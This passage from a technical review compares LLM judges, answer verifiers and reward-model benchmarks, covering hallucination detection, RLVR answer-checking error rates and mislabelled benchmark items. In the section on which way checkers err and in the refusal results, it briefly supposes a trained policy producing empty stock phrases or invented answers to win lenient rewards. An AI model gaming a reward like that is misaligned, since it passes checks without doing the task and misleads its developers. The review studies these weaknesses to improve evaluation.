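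MiniCheck, a small model made to detect hallucinations, nearly matched o1 on question answering and beat it by 11 points on summaries. Like a reward model, it rates each response separately, which gives it an advantage under this scoring rule.

Every judge in the table did worse on summaries than on question answering. The source texts for summaries were longer, averaging 1,754 tokens against 414. The errors also differed in origin, since human annotators had found all the errors in the summaries, while many of the question-answering pairs contain a response that a model made unfaithful on purpose. The results don't show whether the length of the texts or the origin of the errors explains the gap.

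On the support pairs, training a model to reason helped with question answering but not with summaries. Llama 3.3 70B scored 68.0% on the question-answering pairs, and a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 74.0%. Both scored 48.4% on the summary pairs.

The refusal results are more worrying for training. When the documents didn't contain the answer, o1 consistently preferred an honest refusal to an invented answer in fewer than half of the pairs, so a policy trained on such verdicts would often be rewarded for inventing an answer. Xu, Bansal and colleagues found that judges did better on these pairs when the prompt named the exact criterion, so part of the problem is that judges favour more substantive responses unless told otherwise.

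In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) used open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters to score responses. The models were only slightly better than chance on part of this benchmark, and most of them favoured short responses. The scoring method probably contributed to that preference, because with ordinary language models it used the raw probability the model gave a response, which favours short text. Training on pairs with source documents improved the models' results, most of all on refusals.

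Records of what an AI agent did are harder to check than prose. Qiu and colleagues altered such records so that they showed the agent inventing a premise, misusing a tool or misreading a result. The best judge was right on 72.4% of the English records, and 13 of the 14 judges scored below 55% on the Chinese ones, where guessing would give 50%.

### Finding every error in a summary

A verdict on a whole summary doesn't show whether the judge found the actual error. In the FINAL benchmark, Peisakhovsky and colleagues instead ask the judge to list every inconsistency in its own words. One example is a summary that gives both Apollo 11 astronauts' ages as 39 when the article says that Neil Armstrong was 38. The benchmark has 1,405 summaries, and GPT-4o matches each judge's list with the annotators' list. Three measures follow from the matches:

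$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\text{matched errors}}{\text{errors the judge listed}}, \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{\text{matched errors}}{\text{errors the annotators listed}}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{Precision} \times \text{Recall}}{\text{Precision} + \text{Recall}}$$

If the annotators list four errors and a judge lists three, two of which match, precision is 0.67, recall is 0.50 and F1 is 0.57. When precision and recall are far apart, F1 is close to the lower one, so a judge can't get a high F1 by listing only its most confident finding or by marking everything as an error.

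Claude 3.5 Sonnet with step-by-step reasoning had the best F1, 0.67. Without reasoning or worked examples, its precision was 0.78 but its recall was only 0.26, for an F1 of 0.40. Across the four models tested, reasoning raised the average F1 from 0.46 to 0.60. In ReFACT, by contrast, asking models to reason lowered most scores, which suggests that reasoning may help more when the judge is given the evidence. This comparison is only suggestive because the two studies mostly used different models.

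For all four models, the most common kind of missed error was a true statement that the article didn't contain, such as the name Ryugu. To find out why, the researchers replaced such statements with false ones of the same type, such as a different city. The detection rate for these was 88.1%. The judges apparently let the original statements pass because they were true, although the task was to check whether the article supported them.

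The wording of the request also affects how well judges detect errors. Judges asked directly whether a summary contained any error were cautious about flagging errors and missed many. They achieved a higher F1 on the same yes-or-no question when they were asked to list every error and any non-empty list was counted as a "yes".

Two judges can have the same accuracy but differ in how readily they flag hallucinations. In the tests by Liu, Xue and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol and Perplexity Decider both scored 82.7% at detecting hallucinations relative to a source text. Perplexity Decider is a much cheaper model that only chooses between fixed verdicts. GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% of the hallucinations but wrongly flagged 28.8% of the clean responses, while Perplexity Decider missed 31.5% and wrongly flagged 3.2%. As a training reward, Perplexity Decider would fail to penalize far more unsupported claims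 than GPT-6 Sol.

### Invented code

Researchers can test factual knowledge about code by running it, without relying on anyone's opinion. A call to a nonexistent function, for example, looks plausible but fails when the program runs. For *DELULU*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) took code from public repositories and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 change one element to create one of four errors: an invented function, an invented parameter, an undefined variable or an import of a nonexistent module. They ran both versions and kept a pair only if the original worked and the altered version failed with the expected type of error. Three experts then reviewed the pairs, leaving 1,951 in seven programming languages.

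A judge sees each version separately and gets credit only if it accepts the original and rejects the altered one. A judge that always gives the same verdict scores 0%, and one that guesses at random on each version scores 25% on average.

| Judge | Invented import (%) | Undefined variable (%) | All four types (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.4 | 98.1 | 92.1 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 75.4 | 96.2 | 88.2 |
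| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.3 | 94.3 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.9 | 94.6 | 82.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.7 | 58.0 | 52.3 |

Undefined variables and invented imports offer the cleanest comparison available between errors visible in the code and errors that require outside knowledge to catch. A judge can find an undefined variable just by reading the code, but to reject an invented import it has to know what the software package contains. All eight judges in the study wrote out their reasoning, and all did best on undefined variables. Invented imports were the hardest error type for five of them, although the paper reports that they were hardest for all eight.

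The ranking of the judges is less reliable than the difference between error types. Erfanian and colleagues selected pairs that had misled a panel of four models, which included GPT-5.2-Codex and two other OpenAI models. This selection puts GPT-5.2-Codex at a disadvantage against the Claude models. The imports would also be much easier for a judge that could run the code or look up the package.

### How good the human labels are

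Few factual claims can be checked by running code, so most hallucination benchmarks depend on human annotators, who often miss errors. To build FINAL, Peisakhovsky and colleagues had a language model suggest possible errors in an older dataset, which people then reviewed. Of 500 summaries labeled consistent in the older dataset, 128 contained an error. The review raised the number of known errors by 31%. Under the old labels, a judge would have lost points for finding one of these errors.

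*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined two established sets of summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged all 1,835 summaries, and two people reviewed cases where the two models and the official label did not all agree, covering all 41 in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval. Among the reviewed cases where both models contradicted the official label, the final decision agreed with the models in 15 of 21 for QAGS-C (71%) and 55 of 63 for SummEval (87%).

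These percentages may be too favourable to the models. The two reviewers, both authors on the paper, saw each model's reasons and the exact words it objected to, but no argument for the official label. They didn't simply defer to the models, though. When only GPT-5 mini disagreed with the label, they sided with it in just 8% of cases in QAGS-C and 30% in SummEval. Nobody reviewed the summaries on which the label and both models agreed, so any mistakes shared by all three went undetected.

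In a larger study, *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) collected chatbot answers to medical questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases, and split them into sections. Medical professionals, medical students and AI researchers annotated the sections first, and a GPT-5 judge checked the same sections. Cecil and Freedman then sent 834 sections, nearly all of them disputed, to medical experts and separately to fact-checkers, both recruited through the online platform Prolific.

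The paper's agreement figures imply that the medical experts found an error in about 84% of these sections and the fact-checkers in about 75%. Measured against these decisions, an individual first annotator had found only about 20% of the errors, while the GPT-5 judge had found 71 to 80%.

The judge's measured precision depended heavily on the choice of labels. It was 2% on the sections where all the first annotators agreed, because they had unanimously marked only six sections as wrong. It was 90% when either group resolved the disputed sections.

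The second figure is probably too high, because the experts and fact-checkers read the judge's comments before making their final decisions. The judge also helped choose which sections they reviewed, which raised its measured recall. New runs of the same judge, whose findings nobody had reviewed, did worse on both measures but still found far more errors than an individual annotator.

Expert review doesn't produce a definitive answer either. Two medical experts agreed on 81% of the sections they both reviewed, and two fact-checkers agreed on 67%. The medical experts called almost everything an error, so they would often have agreed by chance. Their agreement was 0.05 on a statistic that corrects for this, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as an error, because reviewers sometimes counted missing information and faulty citations.

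Cecil and Freedman found the same problem when they applied the method to MedExpert, an existing set of expert-annotated answers on pregnancy and young adults' mental health. Medical experts reviewed a sample of disputed sections and upheld 78% of the errors that only the GPT-5 judge had reported. Some of these errors were trivial or outside what MedExpert's annotators had been looking for, but one was a claim about how much bleeding is normal after amniocentesis, a prenatal test.

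Results like these make it hard to interpret GPT-6 Sol's false alarms on 28.8% of clean responses. A response counts as clean if human annotators found nothing wrong with it, so some of the alarms may point to real errors that the annotators missed. Without a second review, there is no way to tell how many.

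## Checking an answer against a reference

A judge that has the correct answer in front of it doesn't need to know the fact or look it up. It only has to decide whether a response agrees with that answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), this decision is the reward. For a question *x*, a reference answer *y*\* and a response *y*, a verifier returns

$$V(x, y^*, y) \in \{0, 1\}$$

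An ordinary reward model sees only *x* and *y* and gives a relative score, whereas a verifier has to accept or reject each response outright. Ideally, *V* equals *v*(*x*, *y*), which is 1 when the response really is correct. The two ways of failing have separate rates:

$$\text{FPR} = P(V = 1 \mid v = 0), \qquad \text{FNR} = P(V = 0 \mid v = 1)$$

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect responses that the verifier accepts, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct responses that it rejects. If a share *π* of all responses is correct, then

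$$\text{Accuracy} = 1 - \pi \cdot \text{FNR} - (1 - \pi) \cdot \text{FPR}$$

So a verifier's accuracy can change with the mix of responses even if both error rates stay the same.

Developers use three kinds of checker. A rule-based checker is a program that extracts the final answer from a response, puts it into a standard form and compares it with the reference. The best-known one for mathematics is math-verify, an open-source library from Hugging Face. A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that is given the question, the reference and the response. A trained verifier is a language model, usually small, that is fine-tuned only to check answers.

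### What counts as the same answer

Suppose the reference is 1/2 and a response ends with 0.5. A program that compares them as text rejects the response. A program that converts both to numbers accepts it. A program that does algebra also accepts it, because subtracting one from the other and simplifying gives zero.

Comparing numbers requires some tolerance, because a fraction such as 1/3 has no exact decimal form. One of the checkers in Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tries a text match first, then a numerical comparison, then algebra. Its numerical step accepts an answer *a* for a reference *b* if

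$$|a - b| \le 10^{-4}\,|b|$$

This checker accepts 0.33333 for 1/3 but not 0.333. It also accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000, because the permitted error grows with the size of the answer. Xin found that it accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, and none when the reference was smaller.

An answer can have the same value as the reference and still be wrong, as when a question asks for 0.5 as a fraction and the answer is "0.5". A verifier therefore needs the question too, but the rule-based checkers that Xin tested compare only the answer with the reference.

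Xin measured how often these checkers reject a correct answer because of its form. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, so every rejection had to be an error.

| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted (%) |
|---|---|
| Text normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2 |
| Text, number and algebra in turn | 87.3 |
| math-verify, default setting for LaTeX | 79.9 |
| math-verify, plain expressions only | 53.8 |

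Models usually write formulas in LaTeX. The two math-verify settings disagreed on about half of the pairs, so readers can't tell how a benchmark graded its answers from the library's name alone. Under the default setting, 93.0% of failures came from spaces and punctuation, and few came from difficult formulas. A full stop after an expression could be enough for a rejection. The text normaliser had more trouble converting between fractions and decimals, and rejected about a quarter of rewrites such as 1/2 to 0.5. The checker that tries three methods in turn never rejected an equivalent answer it could read, but it returned no verdict on 12.7% of equivalent answers.

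These figures aren't error rates for real responses, which contain stray punctuation less often than Xin's rewrites do. The ranking also depends on 2,000 reference answers that Xin generated artificially. Without them, the text normaliser drops to 87.8%, just behind the three-step checker's 88.3%. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports that math-verify can also fail on kinds of answer it doesn't support, such as several values for one problem.

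### VerifyBench

Yan and colleagues drew VerifyBench's questions on mathematics, logic and general reasoning from 41 sources that include reference answers. They used Llama 3.3 70B to sort the questions by whether the answer was a number, a mathematical expression, a choice from fixed options, or free text. They left out proofs and open-ended questions, then sampled 2,000 questions for each answer type.

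Next, 22 models answered each of the 8,000 questions once. Llama 3.3 graded the 176,000 responses, and the researchers kept four per question, two it accepted and two it rejected. At least two people then judged each response, and a more senior annotator settled disagreements. The final benchmark has 250 questions of each type, each with one correct and one incorrect response, for a total of 2,000 items.

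The annotators could see Llama's verdicts as they worked, which may have influenced them. But they evidently overruled those verdicts often, because Llama 3.3 matches only 83.25% of the final labels. The table gives accuracy on this set and on VerifyBench-Hard, a smaller set of disputed cases. CompassVerifier and xVerify are trained verifiers.

| Checker | Kind | VerifyBench (%) | VerifyBench-Hard (%) |
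|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Prompted judge | 95.85 | 87.90 |
| Qwen3-32B | Prompted judge | 95.80 | 71.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Prompted judge | 95.15 | 86.60 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted judge | 93.15 | 72.60 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | Trained verifier | 92.55 | 87.90 |
| xVerify-8B | Trained verifier | 91.95 | 83.10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Prompted judge | 83.25 | 54.70 |
| xVerify-0.5B | Trained verifier | 82.50 | 78.10 |
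| math-verify | Rule-based | 66.95 | 76.00 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Prompted judge | 60.95 | 33.90 |

On the standard set, a good prompted judge misjudges about one response in twenty. math-verify does reasonably well on numbers (85.6%) but is barely above chance on free text (51.6%), which it wasn't designed to compare.

Some of the remaining errors are debatable. One question asks for the difference between five apples picked and six left on the tree. The reference answer is 1. The annotators accepted a response of −1, but a gpt-oss judge didn't. At least one official label looks wrong. In a question about hyperbolas, the reference range starts at (1 + √5)/2 and the response's range starts at √((3 + √5)/2). The benchmark labels the response incorrect, but the judge accepted it after squaring the first number to show that the two are equal.

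### How VerifyBench-Hard selects its items

For the harder set, 18 open models produced about 1.45 million responses. Five models (Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-32B), some of which were also among the 18, then graded them. Yan and colleagues kept the responses on which the five judges split three to two, sampled 2,000 of these and had people label them without seeing any model's verdict. They then removed unsuitable items, which left 1,000.

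In one item, the task is to put 19 words in alphabetical order. The response gets the order right but leaves out "cortex" and "foot". A judge that checks only the order can easily miss the omission.

The selection puts a ceiling on the scores of the five models that made it. On every item, either three of them were right or two were. If the majority was right on a share *m* of the items, their average accuracy on the verdicts used for selection was

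$$0.4 + 0.2\,m$$

which can't exceed 60%. No such limit applies to a model outside the group. The five reported scores average 60.6%, slightly over the ceiling, so at least some of the verdicts must have changed when the researchers ran the models again for the results.

Qwen3-32B illustrates the handicap. It ties with gpt-oss-120b on the standard set but trails it by 16 points on the hard one. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model from the same family that was not used in the selection, scores almost four points lower than Qwen3-32B on the standard set but slightly higher on the hard set, at 72.4%. The gap between Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b is therefore a poor guide to how they would compare on an independent set of hard cases. The method also leaves out every response that all five models misjudged, so it may miss the hardest items.

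Scores also depend on the mix of labels. Always answering "incorrect" scores 70.9% on VerifyBench-Hard but only 50% on VerifyBench, which explains how math-verify can score higher on the hard set. If math-verify never accepted a wrong answer, its scores would imply that it rejected 66% of the correct responses in VerifyBench and 82% of those in VerifyBench-Hard. The higher rejection rate would still lose it fewer points on VerifyBench-Hard, because a smaller share of the responses there are correct.

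CompassVerifier-32B and gpt-oss-120b tie overall, but their scores differ by answer type. CompassVerifier scores higher on multiple-choice items (95.6% against 92.6%), which make up 43% of the hard set, while gpt-oss-120b scores higher on numerical answers (84.1% against 80.6%). A developer whose training questions all have numerical answers would do better to compare the scores on numerical answers than the overall scores.

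### Taking the reference away

Yan and colleagues also asked 12 of the prompted judges to grade the standard set without the reference answers. Eleven of them scored between 5.6 and 19 points lower. Qwen3-32B fell from 95.8% to 78.9%, and Qwen3-1.7B from 81.1% to 62.1%. The exception, Llama 3.2 1B, stayed at about 44%. Its score had little room to fall because it was already below the 50% expected from guessing.

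Without a reference, a judge has to solve the problem itself, and its mistakes carry over into its verdict. When there is a reference, Yan and colleagues instruct the judge in their prompt to compare only the final answers and ignore errors in the reasoning. A response that reaches the right answer by a bad argument therefore counts as correct.

Ordinary reward models can't use a reference. Each VerifyBench question has one correct and one incorrect response, so the researchers could test these models on pairs, where guessing scores 50%. Four general-purpose reward models scored between 62.4% and 69.6%. The one that did best on the original RewardBench, with 93.3%, scored only 63.5% on VerifyBench. Two domain-specific reward models did better, at 75.9% and 78.0%, but all six scored well below a good judge with the reference.

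### VerifierBench and CompassVerifier

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CompassVerifier*, built a similar benchmark called VerifierBench and trained a verifier on responses left out of it. They began with more than 1.3 million responses from over 50 models. They had three sizes of Qwen2.5 grade each response and discarded those on which all three agreed, because even weak models could grade them. DeepSeek-V3 then graded the rest several times with different prompts. The researchers used the responses on which its verdicts agreed for training, and people labelled about 5,000 of the others. The final test set has 2,817 items.

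VerifierBench labels 1,092 responses correct, 1,526 incorrect and 199 invalid. A response is invalid if, for example, it breaks off halfway, repeats itself endlessly or refuses to answer, or if the question or reference is defective. The separate label is useful to developers because a model that ran out of space before answering needs a different fix than one that answered wrongly. The main results treat invalid responses as incorrect, so a verifier that rejected every response would be right on 61% of the items.

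| Verifier | Accuracy (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.9 | 42.1 |
| GPT-4o | 76.4 | 59.1 |
| xVerify-8B | 80.8 | 70.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.1 | 69.8 |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 87.5 | 83.4 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 90.8 | 87.7 |

These are averages over four subject areas. The F1 scores expose judges that gain accuracy by rejecting a lot.

CompassVerifier is a Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned on 96,832 examples. A little over half, 54,420, came straight from the filtering process. Another 18,118 train it to recognise equivalent formulas. For these, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote reference answers in up to three other forms, and an algebra program checked that each was still equal to the original. The remaining 24,294 target known mistakes. Experts reviewed 5,000 graded responses and noted why verifiers had gone wrong, the researchers grouped these reasons into types of error, and DeepSeek-V3 wrote new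 examples of each type.

Most of the gain in accuracy came from the plain examples, which raised the 7-billion-parameter version from its starting model's 57.9% to 84.0%. Adding the formulas and the targeted mistakes raised accuracy to 87.5%.

The types of error also show that verification depends on conventions. Liu and colleagues count a response as incorrect if it gives the right answer and then changes it, but as correct if it picks the right option while expressing serious doubt. If the question asks for a simplified expression, they reject an equivalent one that isn't fully simplified. These conventions are reasonable, but a general-purpose judge has to infer them from a prompt, whereas CompassVerifier learned them from thousands of examples.

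CompassVerifier has other advantages on its own benchmark. Its training examples came from the same process as the test items, and the general-purpose models had to give a verdict without reasoning first. DeepSeek-V3 is also at a disadvantage, because the items sent to human annotators were ones on which it had given conflicting verdicts. On VerifyBench-Hard, a more independent test, CompassVerifier-32B only ties with the best prompted judge, though that is still a good result for a model with about a quarter as many parameters.

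xVerify, which learned from GPT-4o's verdicts, outperforms GPT-4o on both VerifierBench and VerifyBench-Hard. Its smallest version, with half a billion parameters, beats GPT-4o on the hard set by 5.5 points. Specialised training can evidently make up for a great deal of size when the task is only to compare two answers.

### Which way each kind of checker errs

Accuracy doesn't show whether a verifier is too strict or too lenient, and the two faults affect training differently. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors in RLVR and related settings. The table gives some of the error rates it collected.

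| Checker | Material | False positives (%) | False negatives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | MATH-500 problems | 0 | 10.4 |
| Language-model verifier | MATH-500 problems | 33.6 | 16.2 |
| Weak judge with a rubric | Medical answers | 10.3 | 6.8 |
| Weak judge with a rubric | Science answers | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | Wrong answers made by altering correct ones | 2.0 | 39.2 |

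Rule-based checkers for mathematics mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them on responses from a strong reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. But they recognised as few as 78% of the correct answers on Skywork-OR1, a difficult set of training problems, and fewer than 60% on general science questions. They also missed more correct answers from stronger models, probably because stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers can be written in more ways. The study's correctness labels came from GPT-4o and agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 1,000.

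A rule-based checker's rejections are still right more often than not. In Huang and colleagues' data, about 17% of the responses that math-verify did not accept were correct. In a larger audit by Xu and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. Both figures are shares of rejected responses, so they differ from the false negative rate, which is the share of correct responses that the checker rejects.

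Huang and colleagues combined the two approaches. Their hybrid verifier accepts whatever the rules accept and sends only the rejected responses to a language model. A correct answer is then lost only if both reject it:

$$\text{FNR}_{\text{hybrid}} = \text{FNR}_{\text{rules}} \times \text{FNR}_{\text{model}}$$

where the last term is the model's rate on correct answers that the rules have already rejected. If the rules miss 14% of correct answers and the model misses 41% of those, the hybrid misses under 6%. The price is that it also accepts every wrong answer that either of them accepts. In practice, a hybrid with a 1.5-billion-parameter model recognised about three percentage points more of the correct answers than the rules did alone, and over 98% of the answers it accepted were correct.

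As the second stage, trained verifiers do better than models not trained for verification. Among the responses that math-verify hadn't accepted, xVerify-3B accepted 78% of the correct ones, and 90% of the responses it accepted were correct. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model without that training accepted 59% of the correct ones, and 79% of the responses it accepted were correct.

Language-model verifiers lean towards accepting wrong answers. Liu and colleagues found a sign of this when people labelled responses that models disagreed on, and most were incorrect. Most of the disputed responses in VerifyBench-Hard are incorrect too. The direct measurements in the table are stronger evidence, because most disputed responses would also be incorrect if most responses overall were incorrect, and many of the models that wrote them were small.

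A judge can even accept a response that contains no answer. Gupta and Joshi cite tests by Zhao and colleagues in which the whole response was a single symbol, such as a colon, or a stock phrase for introducing reasoning. Llama 3 70B accepted 80.6% of these on average, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8% and GPT-4o 14.6%. Such responses are rare in an ordinary benchmark, but a policy may learn to produce them if they earn a reward.

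There are exceptions in both directions. AceMath-7B-RM is a language model, but it wrongly rejected far more answers than it wrongly accepted. Xin's three-step checker is rule-based, but it accepted answers that were off by one when the numbers were large. Unit tests for programs often accept too much because they try only a limited number of inputs. The original tests of MBPP, a set of programming problems, passed 15.3% of the programs that an extended set of tests rejected, although inspection showed that only about half of those programs were actually wrong. Tests can also be too strict. In a study of repaired test suites, 61.9% of the tests written by a language model were defective and rejected the reference solution. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a verifier's errors depends more on what it checks and who built it than on whether it is a program or a model.

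### Sixty ways to set up a judge

Even among prompted judges, the direction of the errors depends on the model and the wording of the prompt. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested 60 judge designs by combining ten reasoning models, three prompts of increasing detail and two levels of reasoning effort. Each judge received 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions in many subjects, along with the reference answers and Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses.

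The 60 designs averaged 96.5% accuracy, and the worst reached 92.7%. Much of this accuracy follows from how the researchers set the labels. When at least 90% of the designs gave the same verdict, that verdict became the label, and people decided only the other 47 items. All 60 designs agreed on 429 items, so each was right on those by definition. On another 124 items, at least 90% of the verdicts had to be right. This labeling rule guarantees an average accuracy of at least 90%, and any mistake shared by nearly all the designs would count as correct.

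Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors that are false positives. Leniency averaged 81.3% with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the most detailed one. At the average error rate, a judge makes about 21 errors on the 600 items, so it would accept about 17 wrong answers with the shortest prompt and about 11 with the most detailed one. Accuracy hardly changed, so the detailed prompt mostly replaced false positives with false negatives.

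The choice of model mattered more. On the 124 items where nearly every judge agreed, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Terra and gpt-oss-120b erred only by rejecting correct answers, while Gemini 3.7 Flash erred only by accepting wrong ones. Gemini may have favoured responses from a related model. The other three are further exceptions to the rule that language models accept too many wrong answers, at least on these items.

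Lowering reasoning effort from medium to low affected neither accuracy nor leniency. This fits the task, since comparing two final answers usually takes much less work than solving the problem. However, the study didn't test judges with reasoning switched off, and most of its items were easy to verify. Reasoning may still help when the answers are hard to compare. On VerifyBench-Hard, DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, scored 86.6%, while the general-purpose DeepSeek-V3 scored 79.7%.

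Two designs that differed only in the model gave different verdicts on 4.1% of all items and on 36.5% of the 47 items that people had to decide.

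## Wrong labels and contaminated items

In all these benchmarks, a verdict counts as an error if it differs from the official answer, even when the official answer is wrong. One item in the original RewardBench asks for a program that averages a range of whole numbers, rounds the result to the nearest integer and converts it to binary. The two responses differ only in how they round. For the range from 1 to 2, the average of 1.5 normally rounds up to 2. The program labeled correct gets 1 and the one labeled faulty gets 2, so a judge that checks the rounding is marked wrong.

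### The highest score an honest judge can get

Suppose that a share *e* of a benchmark's pairs have reversed labels, and that a judge picks the truly better response with probability *a* on every pair. The judge scores a point when it and the label are both right or both wrong, so its expected score is

$$S = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + a(1-2e)$$

If 5% of the labels are reversed, a perfect judge scores 95%, a judge that is right 98% of the time scores 93.2%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 86%.

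If 5% of labels are wrong, measured accuracy gaps between judges shrink by only a tenth, so a large benchmark would still rank most judges correctly. The best judges are harder to separate. A judge with 98% true accuracy would have a measured error rate of 6.8%, with 4.9 points coming from pairs where the judge was right and the label was wrong. On a benchmark of 350 pairs, it would trail a perfect judge by about six pairs, while about 17 pairs would have wrong labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports a similar problem in image recognition, where 42 to 48% of the errors made by the five most accurate models were on images flagged as mislabelled.

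Apart from luck, a judge can beat the 95% ceiling only by agreeing with wrong labels. Suppose another judge is right on only 95% of the correctly labelled pairs but agrees with the label on 78% of the mislabelled ones. It scores 94.2%, a point more than the judge with 98% accuracy.

### Finding wrong labels from models' answers

Checking tens of thousands of items by hand is impractical, but models' answers can reveal wrong labels. When an item is mislabelled, better models tend to agree with the official answer less often than weaker ones do. In May 2026 Land and Bikel used this pattern to audit 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, with 114 models dating from 2023 to 2026, including six reward models. Four of the benchmarks were JudgeBench, RM-Bench and the two RewardBenches. The other three were multiple-choice tests: GPQA Diamond, which covers graduate-level science, and versions of the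 mathematics sets MATH and GSM8K.

The method is item response theory, which comes from educational testing. From a table of which test takers answered which questions correctly, it estimates each test taker's ability and each question's properties together. In the four-parameter version, the probability that model *m* gives the official answer to item *i* is

$$P(y_{im}=1) = c_i + (d_i - c_i)\,\sigma\big(a_i(\theta_m - b_i)\big)$$

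Here *θ<sub>m</sub>* is the model's ability and *b<sub>i</sub>* is the item's difficulty. The function *σ* rises from 0 to 1 as ability passes difficulty, and *a<sub>i</sub>* sets how steeply it rises. The floor *c<sub>i</sub>* is the probability for a very weak model, which is about 50% for a pair if the model guesses. The ceiling *d<sub>i</sub>* is the probability for an arbitrarily strong model.

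A correctly labelled pair should have a ceiling, *d*, near 1. With *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = 0.5 and *d* = 1, a weak model with an ability of −2 gives the official answer 56% of the time, and a strong model with an ability of 2 gives it 94% of the time. If the label is wrong and *d* is 0, the weak model gives the official answer 44% of the time and the strong model 6%. Many models also miss hard items that are correctly labelled, but the strongest models usually do best on those items.

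Land and Bikel first estimated the models' abilities and then held them fixed. They fitted each item twice, once with the ceiling forced to 1 and once with it forced to 0, and compared how well the two versions explained the models' answers:

$$\Delta\ell_i = \ell_i(d_i = 0) - \ell_i(d_i = 1)$$

Here *ℓ<sub>i</sub>* is the average log-likelihood of the answers, and a higher value means a better fit. A positive difference means stronger models agreed with the official answer less often, so the test flags the item as a likely mislabel. The researchers had already dropped 1,822 items, mostly because every model that writes text gave the same answer. The test flagged 874 of the remaining 19,164.

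### How far to trust the flags

Of the flagged items, 81% were wrong or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. An item is subjective if either response could reasonably be preferred. Among the 200 most strongly flagged items, precision was 95%, excluding subjective items. A much simpler method, ranking items by how often the ten most capable models disagreed with the official answer, had a precision of 91.5%.

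The labels behind these percentages came from GPT-5.4, which read each item and arguments from up to three models on each side, then decided whether the official answer was right. Land and Bikel reviewed the most strongly flagged items by hand and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes upheld an official answer when "subjective" would have been a better verdict. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models, but removing it hardly changed the ranking.

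A mistake that strong models share is harder to rule out, because it would trigger a flag and GPT-5.4 would probably accept it. The test flagged six GPQA questions, whose answers experts had written and checked. The researchers treat these as false alarms, in which weaker models guessed and stronger ones chose the same plausible wrong option.

The test also misses many problems. If 3% of the 18,290 unflagged items are wrong or subjective, that is about 550 items, compared with about 710 among the flagged ones. The test would then have found a little over half of the problem items, and about 6.6% of all tested items would have a problem.

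Language models often disagree about which labels are wrong. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) audited the 8,552 test pairs of HH-RLHF, a human preference dataset. Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed 450 suspicious pairs, each alongside a contrasting pair on a similar topic, and confirmed 191 errors. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed the same material. The three models agreed on only 48% of the cases, and all three confirmed only 38 errors. Repairing or removing the 191 pairs raised one model's score only from 68.45% to 69.18%. Disagreement is more likely over preferences than over correctness, but many RewardBench items also depend on judgments of quality.

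### Where the wrong labels come from

Land and Bikel trace many errors to the rules that benchmarks use to assign labels. In RM-Bench, a summary of a correct response keeps the label "correct" even if it has lost the useful content. One task is to write a program that finds the elements two arrays have in common. The benchmark ranks a single sentence that restates the task above a working program.

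Whether such an item is mislabelled can depend on the standard. In RM-Bench, the correct response is the one without a planted error, whereas GPT-5.4 had to choose the response that was better overall. A detailed answer with one small mistake can therefore be the better response overall even though RM-Bench labels it incorrect.

Other errors come from the source dataset. One JudgeBench question, taken from MMLU-Pro, gives the curved path of prey dropped by a hawk and asks how far the prey travels. The correct answer is 209.1 metres, but MMLU-Pro's makers introduced an error when they expanded the question to ten options, and the answer key lists 198.7. One response in the pair gives 198.7 and the other 202.7. Both are wrong, but JudgeBench labels the first as the winner because it matches the key.

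The remaining problem items have no single best answer. Another JudgeBench question asks for the geometric mean of 8 and −10. One response gives a complex number, and the other says the mean is undefined, as is the usual convention for real numbers. The answer key accepts only the complex number.

### Rates for each benchmark

The table adds up the flags that Land and Bikel list for each part of each benchmark. The counts exclude the items dropped before the test.

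| Benchmark | Items tested | Flagged | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 1,373 | 139 | 10.1 |
| JudgeBench | 241 | 21 | 8.7 |
| RM-Bench | 9,102 | 596 | 6.5 |
| RewardBench | 2,126 | 86 | 4.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 165 | 6 | 3.6 |
| MATH, multiple-choice | 4,861 | 21 | 0.4 |
| GSM8K, multiple-choice | 1,296 | 5 | 0.4 |

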